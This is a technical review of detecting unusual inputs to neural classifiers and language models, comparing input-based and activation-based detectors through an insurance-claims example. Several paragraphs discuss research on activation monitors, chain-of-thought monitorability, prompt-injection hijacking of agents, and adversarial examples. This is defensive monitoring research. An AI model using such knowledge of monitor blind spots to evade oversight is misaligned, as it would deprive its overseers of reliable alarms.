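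Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that a classifier which models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance assigns probabilities in the same form as the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. The method still worked well on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unusual images, the combination on which likelihood failed badly. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for the network's confidence. Combining layers and slightly adjusting each input before scoring raised its AUROC to 0.991.

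House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, and detection is much harder when the unusual images are new classes from the same collection. When a classifier is trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and the other four are novelties, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.60, compared with about 0.88 for the classifier's highest raw class score. The insurer is more likely to face this kind of novelty, since a pet-sitting bill resembles a vet's bill in most respects.

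### Boxes around the activations seen so far

A box monitor raises an alarm when an activation leaves the range it had on the reference data, which is a simpler rule than measuring distance. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build a monitor for each class. They run the training data through the network, keep the activations of correctly classified inputs, group them into clusters, and draw the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts the network's prediction for a new input if the activations lie inside any of the predicted class's boxes.

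In the example with two activations, the box for "pay" runs from 2 to 4 on the first activation and from −0.5 to 0.5 on the second. If the model decides to pay both new claims, the monitor flags both. A single box around all eight settled claims would run from −4 to 4 on the first activation, so it would contain claim A, which resembles neither class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes this weakness of using one box per layer. Clusters make the boxes tighter, but the monitor still misses a novel input whose activations fall inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues suggest also running another kind of detector for such cases.

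Checking activations against a box takes a single pass through them, and monitoring several layers took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The monitor never raises an alarm on the inputs used to build the boxes, but it avoids false alarms on ordinary new inputs only once the boxes have stopped growing, which requires a lot of data. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class for German traffic signs, so they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%. On handwritten digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms, although larger boxes also caused the monitor to miss more novel inputs.

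A rough calculation shows why wide layers cause false alarms. If the insurer has 10,000 reference claims, an ordinary new claim has a 2/10,001 chance of setting a new high or low on any given activation. With 4,096 activations, that averages 0.82 new extremes per claim. If the activations were independent, 56% of ordinary claims would fall outside the box on at least one activation. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* also describes monitors that tolerate a set number of violations. Tolerating two would cut the false alarms to about 5% of ordinary claims. Real activations are correlated, so the actual figures would differ, but the insurer would probably need some tolerance.

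Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which fit the data more tightly than boxes because they add limits on how pairs of activations vary together. But boxes on four layers caught more novel digits than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and ran in 2 seconds instead of 121. Since the boxes had more layers, the comparison mainly suggests that adding layers improves a monitor with less computation than tightening the shapes does.

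### Feature collapse

All of these detectors rely on the assumption that unusual inputs lead to unusual activations. This assumption often fails because training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so the network may not keep features that don't help with that.

Li and colleagues, for example, trained a network to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on photographs of dogs. Four legs, fur and a face are enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the features that distinguish cats from dogs were of little use for this task. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

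This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezes the whole plane onto a line, and a point that started far from both clusters ends up on top of one of them. After that, no distance measure can be used to identify the point as unusual.

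Suppose the claims model in the insurance example stops computing the second activation because it doesn't help separate payments from referrals. Claim B's first activation is 3, the mean for paid claims, so its Mahalanobis distance falls from 9 to 0. If the second activation tracked forged letterheads, no activation detector at that layer can now detect the forgery, though an input detector still might.

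This affects large language models less than small classifiers, since representing many more features helps them predict text of all kinds. But the detector uses a summary of those features. Averaging the activations across a 500-token invoice reduces 500 lists of 4,096 numbers to one, and many different invoices will have the same average.

### Forcing the network to preserve distances

One proposed cure is to require the network, *f*, to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for all inputs *x* and *y*

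L₁ ‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖*x* − *y*‖

with both constants above zero. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have activations that are some distance apart. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the activations.

The usual way to pursue this relies on residual blocks, which add their input to their output, so that *f*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*). Suppose *g* never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor *s*, with *s* below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

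‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖ ≥ ‖*x* − *y*‖ − ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)‖ ≥ (1 − *s*) ‖*x* − *y*‖

so the block can shrink distances by a limited factor but can't eliminate them. To keep *s* small, developers use spectral normalisation. During training they repeatedly estimate each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector, and scale the matrix down when this exceeds a limit.

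The guarantee is weak even in theory. If *s* is 0.9, one block may shrink a distance to a tenth of its size, and ten blocks in a row may shrink it to a ten-billionth. In practice there is usually no guarantee at all, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Most developers set the limit above 1 because this works better, and the argument above then no longer applies. More fundamentally, image networks reduce the number of dimensions as they go, and the paper proves that a function from *n* dimensions to fewer than *n* can't be bi-Lipschitz.

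The formal proof uses topology, but they also give a more intuitive argument. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns it into 640 features. Near any image, the features respond to small changes in at most 640 independent directions. That leaves at least 2,432 directions in which a small step of length ε changes the features only on the order of ε². After each step, we can find another such direction that doesn't lead back, and step again. Covering a total distance *C* takes *C*/ε steps, so the features change by about *C*ε overall. With smaller steps, we can bring this change as close to zero as we like and still end up a distance on the order of *C* away. Therefore, some pairs of very different inputs always have nearly identical features.

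Still, spectral normalisation seems to help, and Smith and colleagues offer an explanation. When an image network reduces resolution, it discards fine detail and keeps broad patterns. They prove that, under certain conditions, a normalised residual block preserves differences in these broad patterns, which then survive the loss of resolution. The proof requires the two images being compared to differ mainly in broad patterns rather than fine detail, and they don't show that this remains true from layer to layer. The explanation also doesn't obviously apply to text, where changing one word can change whether a claim is valid.

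Experiments give the constraint some support. In one test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, a model without it distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498), while a model with it scored 0.959. But the unconstrained model used an older architecture without residual connections, which may explain part of the difference. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained a residual network with spectral normalisation and then fitted a Gaussian to each class's features. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.979, against 0.944 for an ordinary network's uncertainty and 0.977 for five networks combined. The gain over the ordinary network was smaller on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes (0.913 against 0.894), and the five networks combined did best (0.921).

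In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested the components separately and found that residual connections account for most of the reduction in feature collapse. The full constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on harder ones, such as CIFAR-100 and medical images. It also made the networks worse at classifying shifted inputs. For example, a network that has to preserve colour does worse on coloured digits after training on black-and-white ones. Pretraining on a large, varied collection of photographs improved both detection and accuracy, which suggests that broad pretraining helps more than a geometric constraint.

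The constraint also undermines the reason for reading activations. If a network preserved input distances perfectly, distances between activations would equal distances between inputs, and the Portuguese invoice would look as unusual in the activations as it does in the input. The insurer wants the model to ignore some differences and keep others, but a bi-Lipschitz constraint applies to all differences alike. It would also have to be part of training, so an insurer that downloads a finished model can't easily add it.

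### Missing familiar features, or new ones?

Another explanation for these failures is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that when detectors built on classifiers succeed, they are mostly responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

A classifier computes the score for a class, called a logit, by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. An image of a known object activates many features with large positive weights, so its class gets a high logit. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so even the highest logit is fairly low, and a detector can use this as a sign of novelty. Measurements from the network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes fit this account. On average, a known object pushes about ten features above a given level, while a new one pushes about six.

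The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error. When something hides part of a familiar object, familiar features disappear and the detector raises a false alarm. When a familiar and a new object appear together, the familiar one activates all the usual features and the detector misses the new one. A faded scan of a routine invoice would be an example of the first error. An example of the second would be an invoice for an ear infection with an extra line for €600 of "wellness services". The diagnosis, the clinic and the drugs are all familiar, so the score stays normal, even though a handler ought to see the extra line.

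Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept this as a description of detectors based on logits, but argue that the missing information is often still present before the last step of the classifier. Their "attenuation hypothesis" is that the loss happens in that step. To keep the classes apart, training gives most features a weight close to zero for any one class. An unusual input may strongly activate features that have little weight for the predicted class, and this will hardly change the logit.

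Suppose the weights for a class are 2 and 0.01. An ordinary member of the class with features (5, 0) has a logit of 10, while a strange input with features (5, 8) has a logit of 10.08. A detector that uses the logit would therefore rate the strange input as slightly more familiar than the ordinary one. The two feature vectors point in clearly different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.53, but this difference barely affects the logit because the second weight is so small.

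COSTARR, the detector built by Rabinowitz and colleagues, therefore uses both the features and the features multiplied by their weights. It joins the two lists, measures the cosine similarity between the combined list and its average for the predicted class, and multiplies the result by a rescaled logit. For one ImageNet class, they compared 40 genuine members with the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the members and 8.14 for the unknown images, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

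COSTARR beat earlier methods on all five networks tested, but most of the benefit seems to come from the unweighted features. On one recent network and a carefully cleaned set of unknown images, COSTARR scored 0.812 on a measure of both classifying known images correctly and rejecting unknown ones. A version that used only the similarity of the features scored 0.809, and the best earlier method scored 0.784. On an older network, the full method led the features-only version by more, 0.699 to 0.681.

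This should help detect the wellness services, as long as the claims model represents them somewhere. COSTARR can recover a feature that the last step suppresses, but not one that the network never computed, such as the difference between cats and dogs in a network whose task never required it. The two hypotheses are therefore compatible. A detector may miss a new feature because the network doesn't represent it or because the score doesn't use it, and only the second problem is easy to fix.

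### How much of the failure is in the features?

Li and colleagues tried to measure these two problems separately. They used four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and three sets of unusual images: the textures and iNaturalist photographs from their test of the diffusion transformer, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes. For each pairing of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on examples of both ordinary and unusual features. Real detectors lack this advantage because the novelties aren't known in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate ordinary from unusual features on the harder sets.

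The paper calls the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible classifier might make fewer errors with a curved one. The remaining error does show that some unusual images produce features that are hard to tell from those of ordinary images, even with the correct labels available.

The other part of the failure comes from irrelevant features. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that don't distinguish the unusual images from ordinary ones, and these outweigh the informative directions. To estimate how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the ordinary and unusual features together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by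 more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, the type of network also used in language models, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

The choice of directions didn't transfer across datasets. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images worse. The insurer could likewise pick directions that expose pet-sitting bills but make the detector miss forged letterheads. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using only ordinary data, but on the transformers it improved little or not at all on the plain version, and sometimes did worse.

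Even the scaling that defines Mahalanobis distance can make detection worse. Li and colleagues took the features of one network and gradually replaced the measured covariance with a matrix that treats all directions alike, which turns Mahalanobis distance into plain distance. As they did so, the model described the ordinary features less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Lee and colleagues, however, had found that Mahalanobis distance beat plain distance on their own data. An insurer should therefore try both on the kinds of claims it worries about.

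Larger models reduce these problems slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the largest of which was trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size, and choosing the right directions would have recovered much of the difference. So a larger claims model would probably represent more of what makes an invoice unusual, but the insurer would still have to find the relevant directions among thousands.

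### Adding the model's confidence

Distance and confidence are different signals, so combining them could improve detection. Li and colleagues tested the simplest combination by putting the Mahalanobis distance and the network's confidence in its top class on a common scale and adding them. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate method that also combines features with logits, didn't consistently beat the separate scores either.

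The two signals often fail together, because the network computes its confidence from the same features. If it gives dogs and cats the same features, it also gives them the same logits. Confidence has its own weaknesses too. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Conversely, photographs that show several objects get low confidence because more than one label fits, even though such photographs are common in the training data.

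They found the same problem with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right 96% of the time on familiar kinds of text. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary sentence pairs also accepted about 96% of pairs taken from image captions. That need not matter for escalation, because the captions pose the same question and the model may well answer it correctly. But the threshold also accepted 83% of examples from a dataset about answering questions from Wikipedia, which is a different task. A claims model with the same flaw could confidently approve a document that isn't a claim at all.

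## Why do the two disagree, if activations are computed from the input?

A neural network computes its activations from its input by fixed rules. If the insurer runs the claims model twice on the same invoice and policy record, it gets the same activations both times, apart from rounding. The activations therefore contain no facts about the claim that aren't in the input. Yet the two detectors often disagree, and sometimes only the activation detector raises an alarm.

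### An ideal detector could ignore the activations

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short proof that activations add nothing for an ideal detector. Let *O* be everything the model reads, *A* = *f*(*O*) its activations, and *W* whether its decision is wrong. Then

I(*W*; *A* | *O*) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *A* reduces uncertainty about *W* for someone who already knows *O*. Since *O* determines *A*, learning *A* after *O* can't change our estimate of *W*. The argument also applies to decisions. If a rule *h* escalates claims based on their activations, then the rule *h*(*f*(*O*)) escalates exactly the same claims based on the input, so the best rule on the input must be at least as good as the best rule on the activations.

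A rule based on inputs may well be better than one based on activations, because computing activations from the input can discard information. If two insurance claims have the same activations, any rule based on activations treats them alike, even when the insurer should pay one and refuse the other.

The proof allows the input detector to contain a complete copy of the claims model, since computing *h*(*f*(*O*)) means running *f*. Such a detector would effectively be an activation detector. So the result limits what activations can add to a detector that has the whole input, unlimited computation and enough data to find the best rule. Real detectors usually lack at least one of these.

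### Missing context, computation and data

The simplest reason is that the input detector may lack context the model has. The claims model has the policy record, but a detector that reads only the invoice does not. If an ordinary invoice for a hip operation conflicts with a policy that excludes hips, the activations may reflect the conflict, but the detector can't find it. Language models also choose their output words partly at random, and each choice affects later activations, so *O* has to include the words generated so far.

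*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives a related result for models that write out their reasoning. It compares an ideal monitor that reads the input and the written reasoning with one that also reads the internal computation. The possible gap in accuracy depends on the square root of a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the internal computation adds about the outcome once the text is known. If the text monitor reads everything that determines the activations, this quantity is zero, as in Gao's proof.

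Researchers can deliberately widen the gap between the information in the activations and the information in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, added a fixed vector to a model's activations with a randomly chosen sign. The sign could not be inferred from the text, but a monitor with access to the activations could recover it. Without such tampering, the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the strongest control that lacked them. The insurer can easily supply missing context by giving the input detector the policy record too.

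Limited computation is harder to fix. Suppose half of all invoices and half of all policies are in euros and the rest are in Swiss francs, independently of each other, and a payment is wrong exactly when the currencies differ. The two currencies together determine whether the payment is wrong, so they carry one bit of information about it. But a detector that only adds up a weight for each currency can do no better than guess, because knowing one currency doesn't help predict a mismatch. If the claims model has an activation for "currencies differ", the same simple detector becomes perfect when it uses that activation.

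Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a set *V* of prediction rules that an observer can use, and define the usable information in *X* about *W* as

I_V(*X* → *W*) = H_V(*W*) − H_V(*W* | *X*)

where each H_V is the lowest average value of −log *p*(*W*) that any rule in *V* can achieve, without *X* in the first term and with it in the second. If *V* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information, and processing *X* can never increase it. With a restricted *V*, processing can increase it. In the currency example, usable information rises from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but only decryption makes it usable to a reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*,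 build on the same point, that how much structure an observer can find in data depends on how much computation the observer can afford.

Limited data has a similar effect. A detector flexible enough to discover the currency rule needs many examples to avoid fitting noise. A simple detector can be trained on few, but it relies on inputs that have already been processed. The claims model does much of this processing, which it learned from far more text than the insurer has in its claims.

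Gao's experiments fit this explanation. A text-based detector set for at most 5% false alarms caught 38% of high-stakes requests, and adding activations raised this to 64%. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, recall rose from 61% to 72%. But activations brought no gain in predicting whether planted instructions would hijack an agent. The probes were trained with labels, and the text detectors they outperformed were fairly limited, so the gains show that activations made the signal easier to extract, not that the text lacked it.

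### Rarity depends on how we write the data down

Gao's proof concerns detectors designed to catch wrong decisions. Novelty detectors are designed to find rare cases, and they often measure rarity by probability density, which gives input and activation detectors another reason to disagree. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even an exact density can rank the same cases differently depending on the coordinates used to express them.

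Suppose *x* is the amount of a claim in units of €500 and follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so its density is e^(−*x*). Now we express the same amounts as

*y* = √(1 − e^(−*x*))

This loses nothing, since *x* = −log(1 − *y*²) recovers the amount. When a transformation stretches the space around a point, the density there falls in proportion, and when it squeezes the space, the density rises:

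*p*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) / |d*y*/d*x*|

Here d*y*/d*x* = e^(−*x*)/(2*y*), so the density of *y* is simply 2*y*.

| Claim | *x* | Density of *x* | *y* | Density of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| €1,500 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The small claim is more normal than the large one when measured by *x*, but less normal when measured by *y*. If the insurer escalates the 5% of claims with the lowest density, it will review claims above about €1,500 if it uses *x*, but claims below about €26 if it uses *y*, even though neither detector has made an estimation error.

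Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly complete. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible transformation after which the density at every point equals that score. The transformation changes only one coordinate, stretching it where the score should be low and squeezing it where the score should be high. Their proof assumes that the original density is positive throughout a convex region. In an intermediate case, the transformation makes the data uniform, so every claim has the same density and a detector cannot use density to rank them.

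Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't help either. They show that in two or more dimensions, the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier can be swapped without changing the distribution of the data as a whole. Even if an insurer trained its model so that the activations of ordinary claims formed a perfect bell curve, that alone would not determine which claims end up in the tails.

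Nobody designs a network to sabotage a detector, but everyday formats can cause the same trouble. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels spread over a range of colours with a thousand times the volume of the white range, so both groups have about the same density. A detector using the exact density would accept the white pixels, which stand out to any viewer, and flag only one rare shade of dark grey. A trained network also stretches and squeezes its inputs in ways that suit its task but may not suit a detector.

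Text is a partial exception, because a string of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the tokens doesn't change it. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probability still depends on arbitrary choices, such as how to split the text into tokens or which language to write it in. Activations are continuous, so the full problem applies when the insurer measures their density. A perplexity threshold and an activation-density threshold therefore have no common scale, even when both flag 5% of ordinary claims.

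The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Suppose unusual claims are spread evenly between €0 and €2,500, so their density in *x* is 0.2. Dividing this by the density of ordinary claims gives 0.22 for the €50 claim and 4.0 for the €1,500 claim, and the ratios are the same in *y*. But the insurer still has to guess how unusual claims are distributed.

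### Two inputs that split the detectors

The transformations so far were reversible. A network usually also drops some information and combines the rest. Two small examples show how dropping and combining each lead to a disagreement.

In the first example, ordinary claims have two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The model uses only *x*₁, so its activation is *x*₁. A new claim has *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 10. An input detector flags it because it is ten standard deviations from the mean. The activation is 0, which is the average, so an activation detector gives the claim the lowest possible anomaly score.

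Whether this lack of an alarm is desirable depends on what *x*₂ measures. The model should ignore the contrast of the scan, but not signs of a forged letterhead.

Large networks have such blind spots too. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations at a chosen stage for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. When they matched a late stage, many of the images still looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance. But the networks classified them like the original photographs. This happened in all ten vision models, and two speech models showed the same pattern with sounds.

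A detector that reads the matched stage, or any later one, would find almost nothing unusual about these images. An input detector would have a good chance of flagging them, since they look nothing like photographs. An activation detector on an earlier layer might also flag them, because the match generally didn't extend to earlier stages. Feather and colleagues had to search for these images using the network's weights, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how often ordinary customers run into them.

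The second example reverses the disagreement. Let *x*₁ be the dose of a drug and *x*₂ the dog's weight, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99 because heavier dogs get more. The model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.141. Suppose a claim has the values (1.5, −1.5), a large dose for a light dog. A detector that checks each feature separately would not find this unusual, because each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean and about 13% of ordinary values are at least that far out. But the activation is 3, which is 21 standard deviations from its mean.

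The activation detector has no extra information here. An input detector that used the full covariance of the two features would also find the claim 21 standard deviations out, since the squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/0.02 = 450. The activation detector's advantage is that the model has already computed the comparison that matters. The insurer could easily do this itself with two features, but with 100 fields there are 4,950 pairs to compare. In free text, the relevant comparison might be between a diagnosis on page one and a date in the policy, which a good claims model may capture but a covariance matrix won't.

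### What each combination of alarms can mean

The two detectors can produce four combinations of results, and each of these has a harmless explanation and a dangerous one.

| | Activations look ordinary | Activations look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Input looks ordinary** | Benign: a routine claim, decided correctly. Dangerous: a mistake the model makes routinely, so the reference data contain it too. | Benign: a harmless variation in processing, or reference activations from an older version of the model. Dangerous: a bad combination of ordinary details, such as the overdose. |
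| **Input looks unusual** | Benign: useful invariance, as when the model reads a Portuguese invoice as it would a German one. Dangerous: feature collapse, as when the model never registers the forged letterhead. | Benign: a real novelty that the model handles correctly, such as the first invoice for a parrot. Dangerous: a document outside the model's competence, such as a bill for pet-sitting. |

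In the lower-left cell, the input is unusual but the activations are normal. Often this means that the model has recognised something familiar beneath an unfamiliar surface and nobody needs to look, but it can also mean that the network has missed a change that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) calls the second case an "invariance-based adversarial example", an altered input whose correct class has changed while the network's representation of it has stayed the same. Using a specially designed invertible network, the paper changes the content of images from one class to another without altering any number that the final classifier receives. Any activation detector at that layer would give the original and the altered image identical scores.

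The more familiar kind of adversarial example exploits the opposite fault, where a tiny change that people would ignore causes the network to change its answer. Such an input could end up in the upper-right cell if the change is too small for the input detector to flag but large in the activations. So a network can be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others, and activations that look normal can hide the second fault.

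A disagreement is weak evidence of a problem, because most false alarms come from only one detector. If each detector flags 5% of ordinary claims and the false alarms are independent, both flag 0.25% of them and exactly one flags 9.5%. Correlated false alarms would overlap more, but many ordinary claims would still set off only one detector.

### Are activations better coordinates for density?

If density depends on the coordinates, likelihood might fail on images because it is computed over pixels. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether density works better on activations. They took ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and recorded the activations just before the final layer. They then trained a diffusion model to remove noise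 from these activations rather than from images.

Such a model defines a smooth path from any activation vector *z*(0) to a vector of noise *z*(*T*), and the change in density along the path gives the likelihood:

log *p*₀(*z*(0)) = log *p*_T(*z*(*T*)) + ∫ ∇·*f*(*z*(*t*), *t*) d*t*

The first term on the right is the density of the end point under a Gaussian. The second adds up how much the path stretches or squeezes the space, like the correction term in a normalising flow. Järve and colleagues used the full likelihood as one score and the first term alone, called "end point" here, as another. A third score, TKDL, takes the classifier's five most probable classes and measures how clearly one of them beats the others at helping the diffusion model predict the noise.

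The six methods compared with these scores used the same classifiers and did well on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. "Near" means unusual images similar to the training data, and "far" means more obvious novelties such as textures or house numbers. The figures are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unusual images | Likelihood | End point | TKDL | Nearest neighbour | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
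| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.877 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.809 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.857 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, density in activation space is competitive, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on the house numbers, where the pixel models did badly. On ImageNet-200 it is poor, and a simple Gaussian that ignores correlations between activations did better (0.709 on near images and 0.772 on far ones). Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes. Nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no training, beat all three of their scores in every comparison, so an insurer would have little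 reason to start with the diffusion model.

Järve and colleagues didn't train a matching model on pixels, so their experiment alone can't show that using activations instead of pixels made the difference. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, training one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the activations of a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs. The pixel model assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs, while the activation model correctly assigned higher likelihood to the photographs. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reported a similar result for normalising flows trained on features from a separate, pretrained network, though with an AUROC of only 0.73 on the same pair of datasets.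 It used 1,792 features in place of 3,072 pixel values, so having fewer dimensions can't explain much of the improvement.

The choice of network can matter even more than the choice between pixels and activations. Ding and colleagues also applied their method to ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, using networks trained without labels. The method detected iNaturalist's plants and animals with an AUROC of 0.993 when it used activations from DINOv2, but scored 0.414, worse than chance, when it used activations from MAE. Nearest-neighbour distance did about as well as the diffusion model on DINOv2 and was also below chance on MAE, so the choice of density estimator doesn't explain the gap. The DINOv2 result also suggests that the method can work with a large number of classes, although the number of classes seemed to be why it failed on ImageNet-200.

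There is also a theoretical case for density. Järve and colleagues prove that if unusual inputs are uniformly distributed over the space, no score has a higher AUROC than the density of the ordinary data. This is because the likelihood ratio is the best possible score, and when the unusual data has constant density, ranking by that ratio is the same as ranking by low density.

Whether data is uniform also depends on the coordinates. Claims spread evenly over *x* are not spread evenly over *y*, so density can't be the best score in both. Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation can always make the unusual data uniform. This is often possible for a known distribution, but the insurer doesn't know the distribution and so can't find the transformation. The assumption of uniformity also looks doubtful for activations. When a network gives unusual inputs, such as dogs, almost the same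 activations as ordinary ones, such as cats, the unusual inputs are concentrated in the densest part of the ordinary data, and a search for low density will miss them.

Different networks disagree with each other for the same reason. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) fitted the same kind of diffusion density to features from several pretrained image networks, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. On blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, the AUROC was 0.57 with DINOv2 and 0.98 with ResNet-50. On new classes from CIFAR-100, it was 0.96 with DINOv2 and 0.77 with ResNet-50. DINOv2's features are largely insensitive to image damage, which makes them useful for recognising objects but nearly useless for detecting the damage.

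Bhuyan could predict this from ordinary images alone, by blurring them, adding noise and measuring how far their average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 81 with DINOv2 and by 4,171 with ResNet-50. Ranking six detectors by the size of this fall gave the same order as ranking them by their success on damaged images. The blur and noise were similar to the damage the detectors later faced, so the test may predict less well for other changes.

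The insurer could use the same idea to test whether ordinary-looking activations on an unusual claim reflect useful invariance or feature collapse. It could take settled claims, translate some into Portuguese, and change the treatment date on others to before the policy began. If the invariance is useful, the translation should barely change the activations, while the new date should change them clearly. The insurer would need to compare the activations before and after each edit rather than rely on the novelty score, because an invalid date may move a claim from the middle of the "pay" group to the middle of the "refer" group, where it looks just as ordinary as before.

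## Which errors does each detector catch when the data shift?

Editing settled claims can show which changes affect the activations, but the insurer also needs to know whether alarms tend to coincide with wrong payments. Researchers study this by giving a model data that differ from its reference data and comparing the alarms with the model's mistakes. Few studies compare an input detector directly with an activation detector. Most compare one or the other with another signal, such as the model's confidence, and many measure only how well a detector spots unusual data, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

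### New topics and new styles in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares perplexity with confidence. Perplexity comes from GPT-2, a small language model further trained on the reference texts, so it works as an input detector. Confidence is the highest probability that RoBERTa, a classifier of about the same size, assigns to any class. Confidence comes from the monitored model but isn't a distance between activations, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about activation detectors.

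The experiment covers 14 pairs of English datasets. Two pairs have a semantic shift. In these, the classifier is trained on some topics from a collection of news stories or Wikipedia entries, and the shifted texts cover the remaining topics. The other twelve have a background shift. Some shift from film reviews (SST-2) to business reviews (Yelp) or the reverse, and others shift between collections of sentence pairs (SNLI, MNLI and RTE), where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows AUROCs for telling shifted texts from reference texts, and the change in the classifier's accuracy in percentage points.

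| Trained on | Shifted texts | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news topics | 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct class |
| 4 Wikipedia categories | 10 other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | No correct class |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
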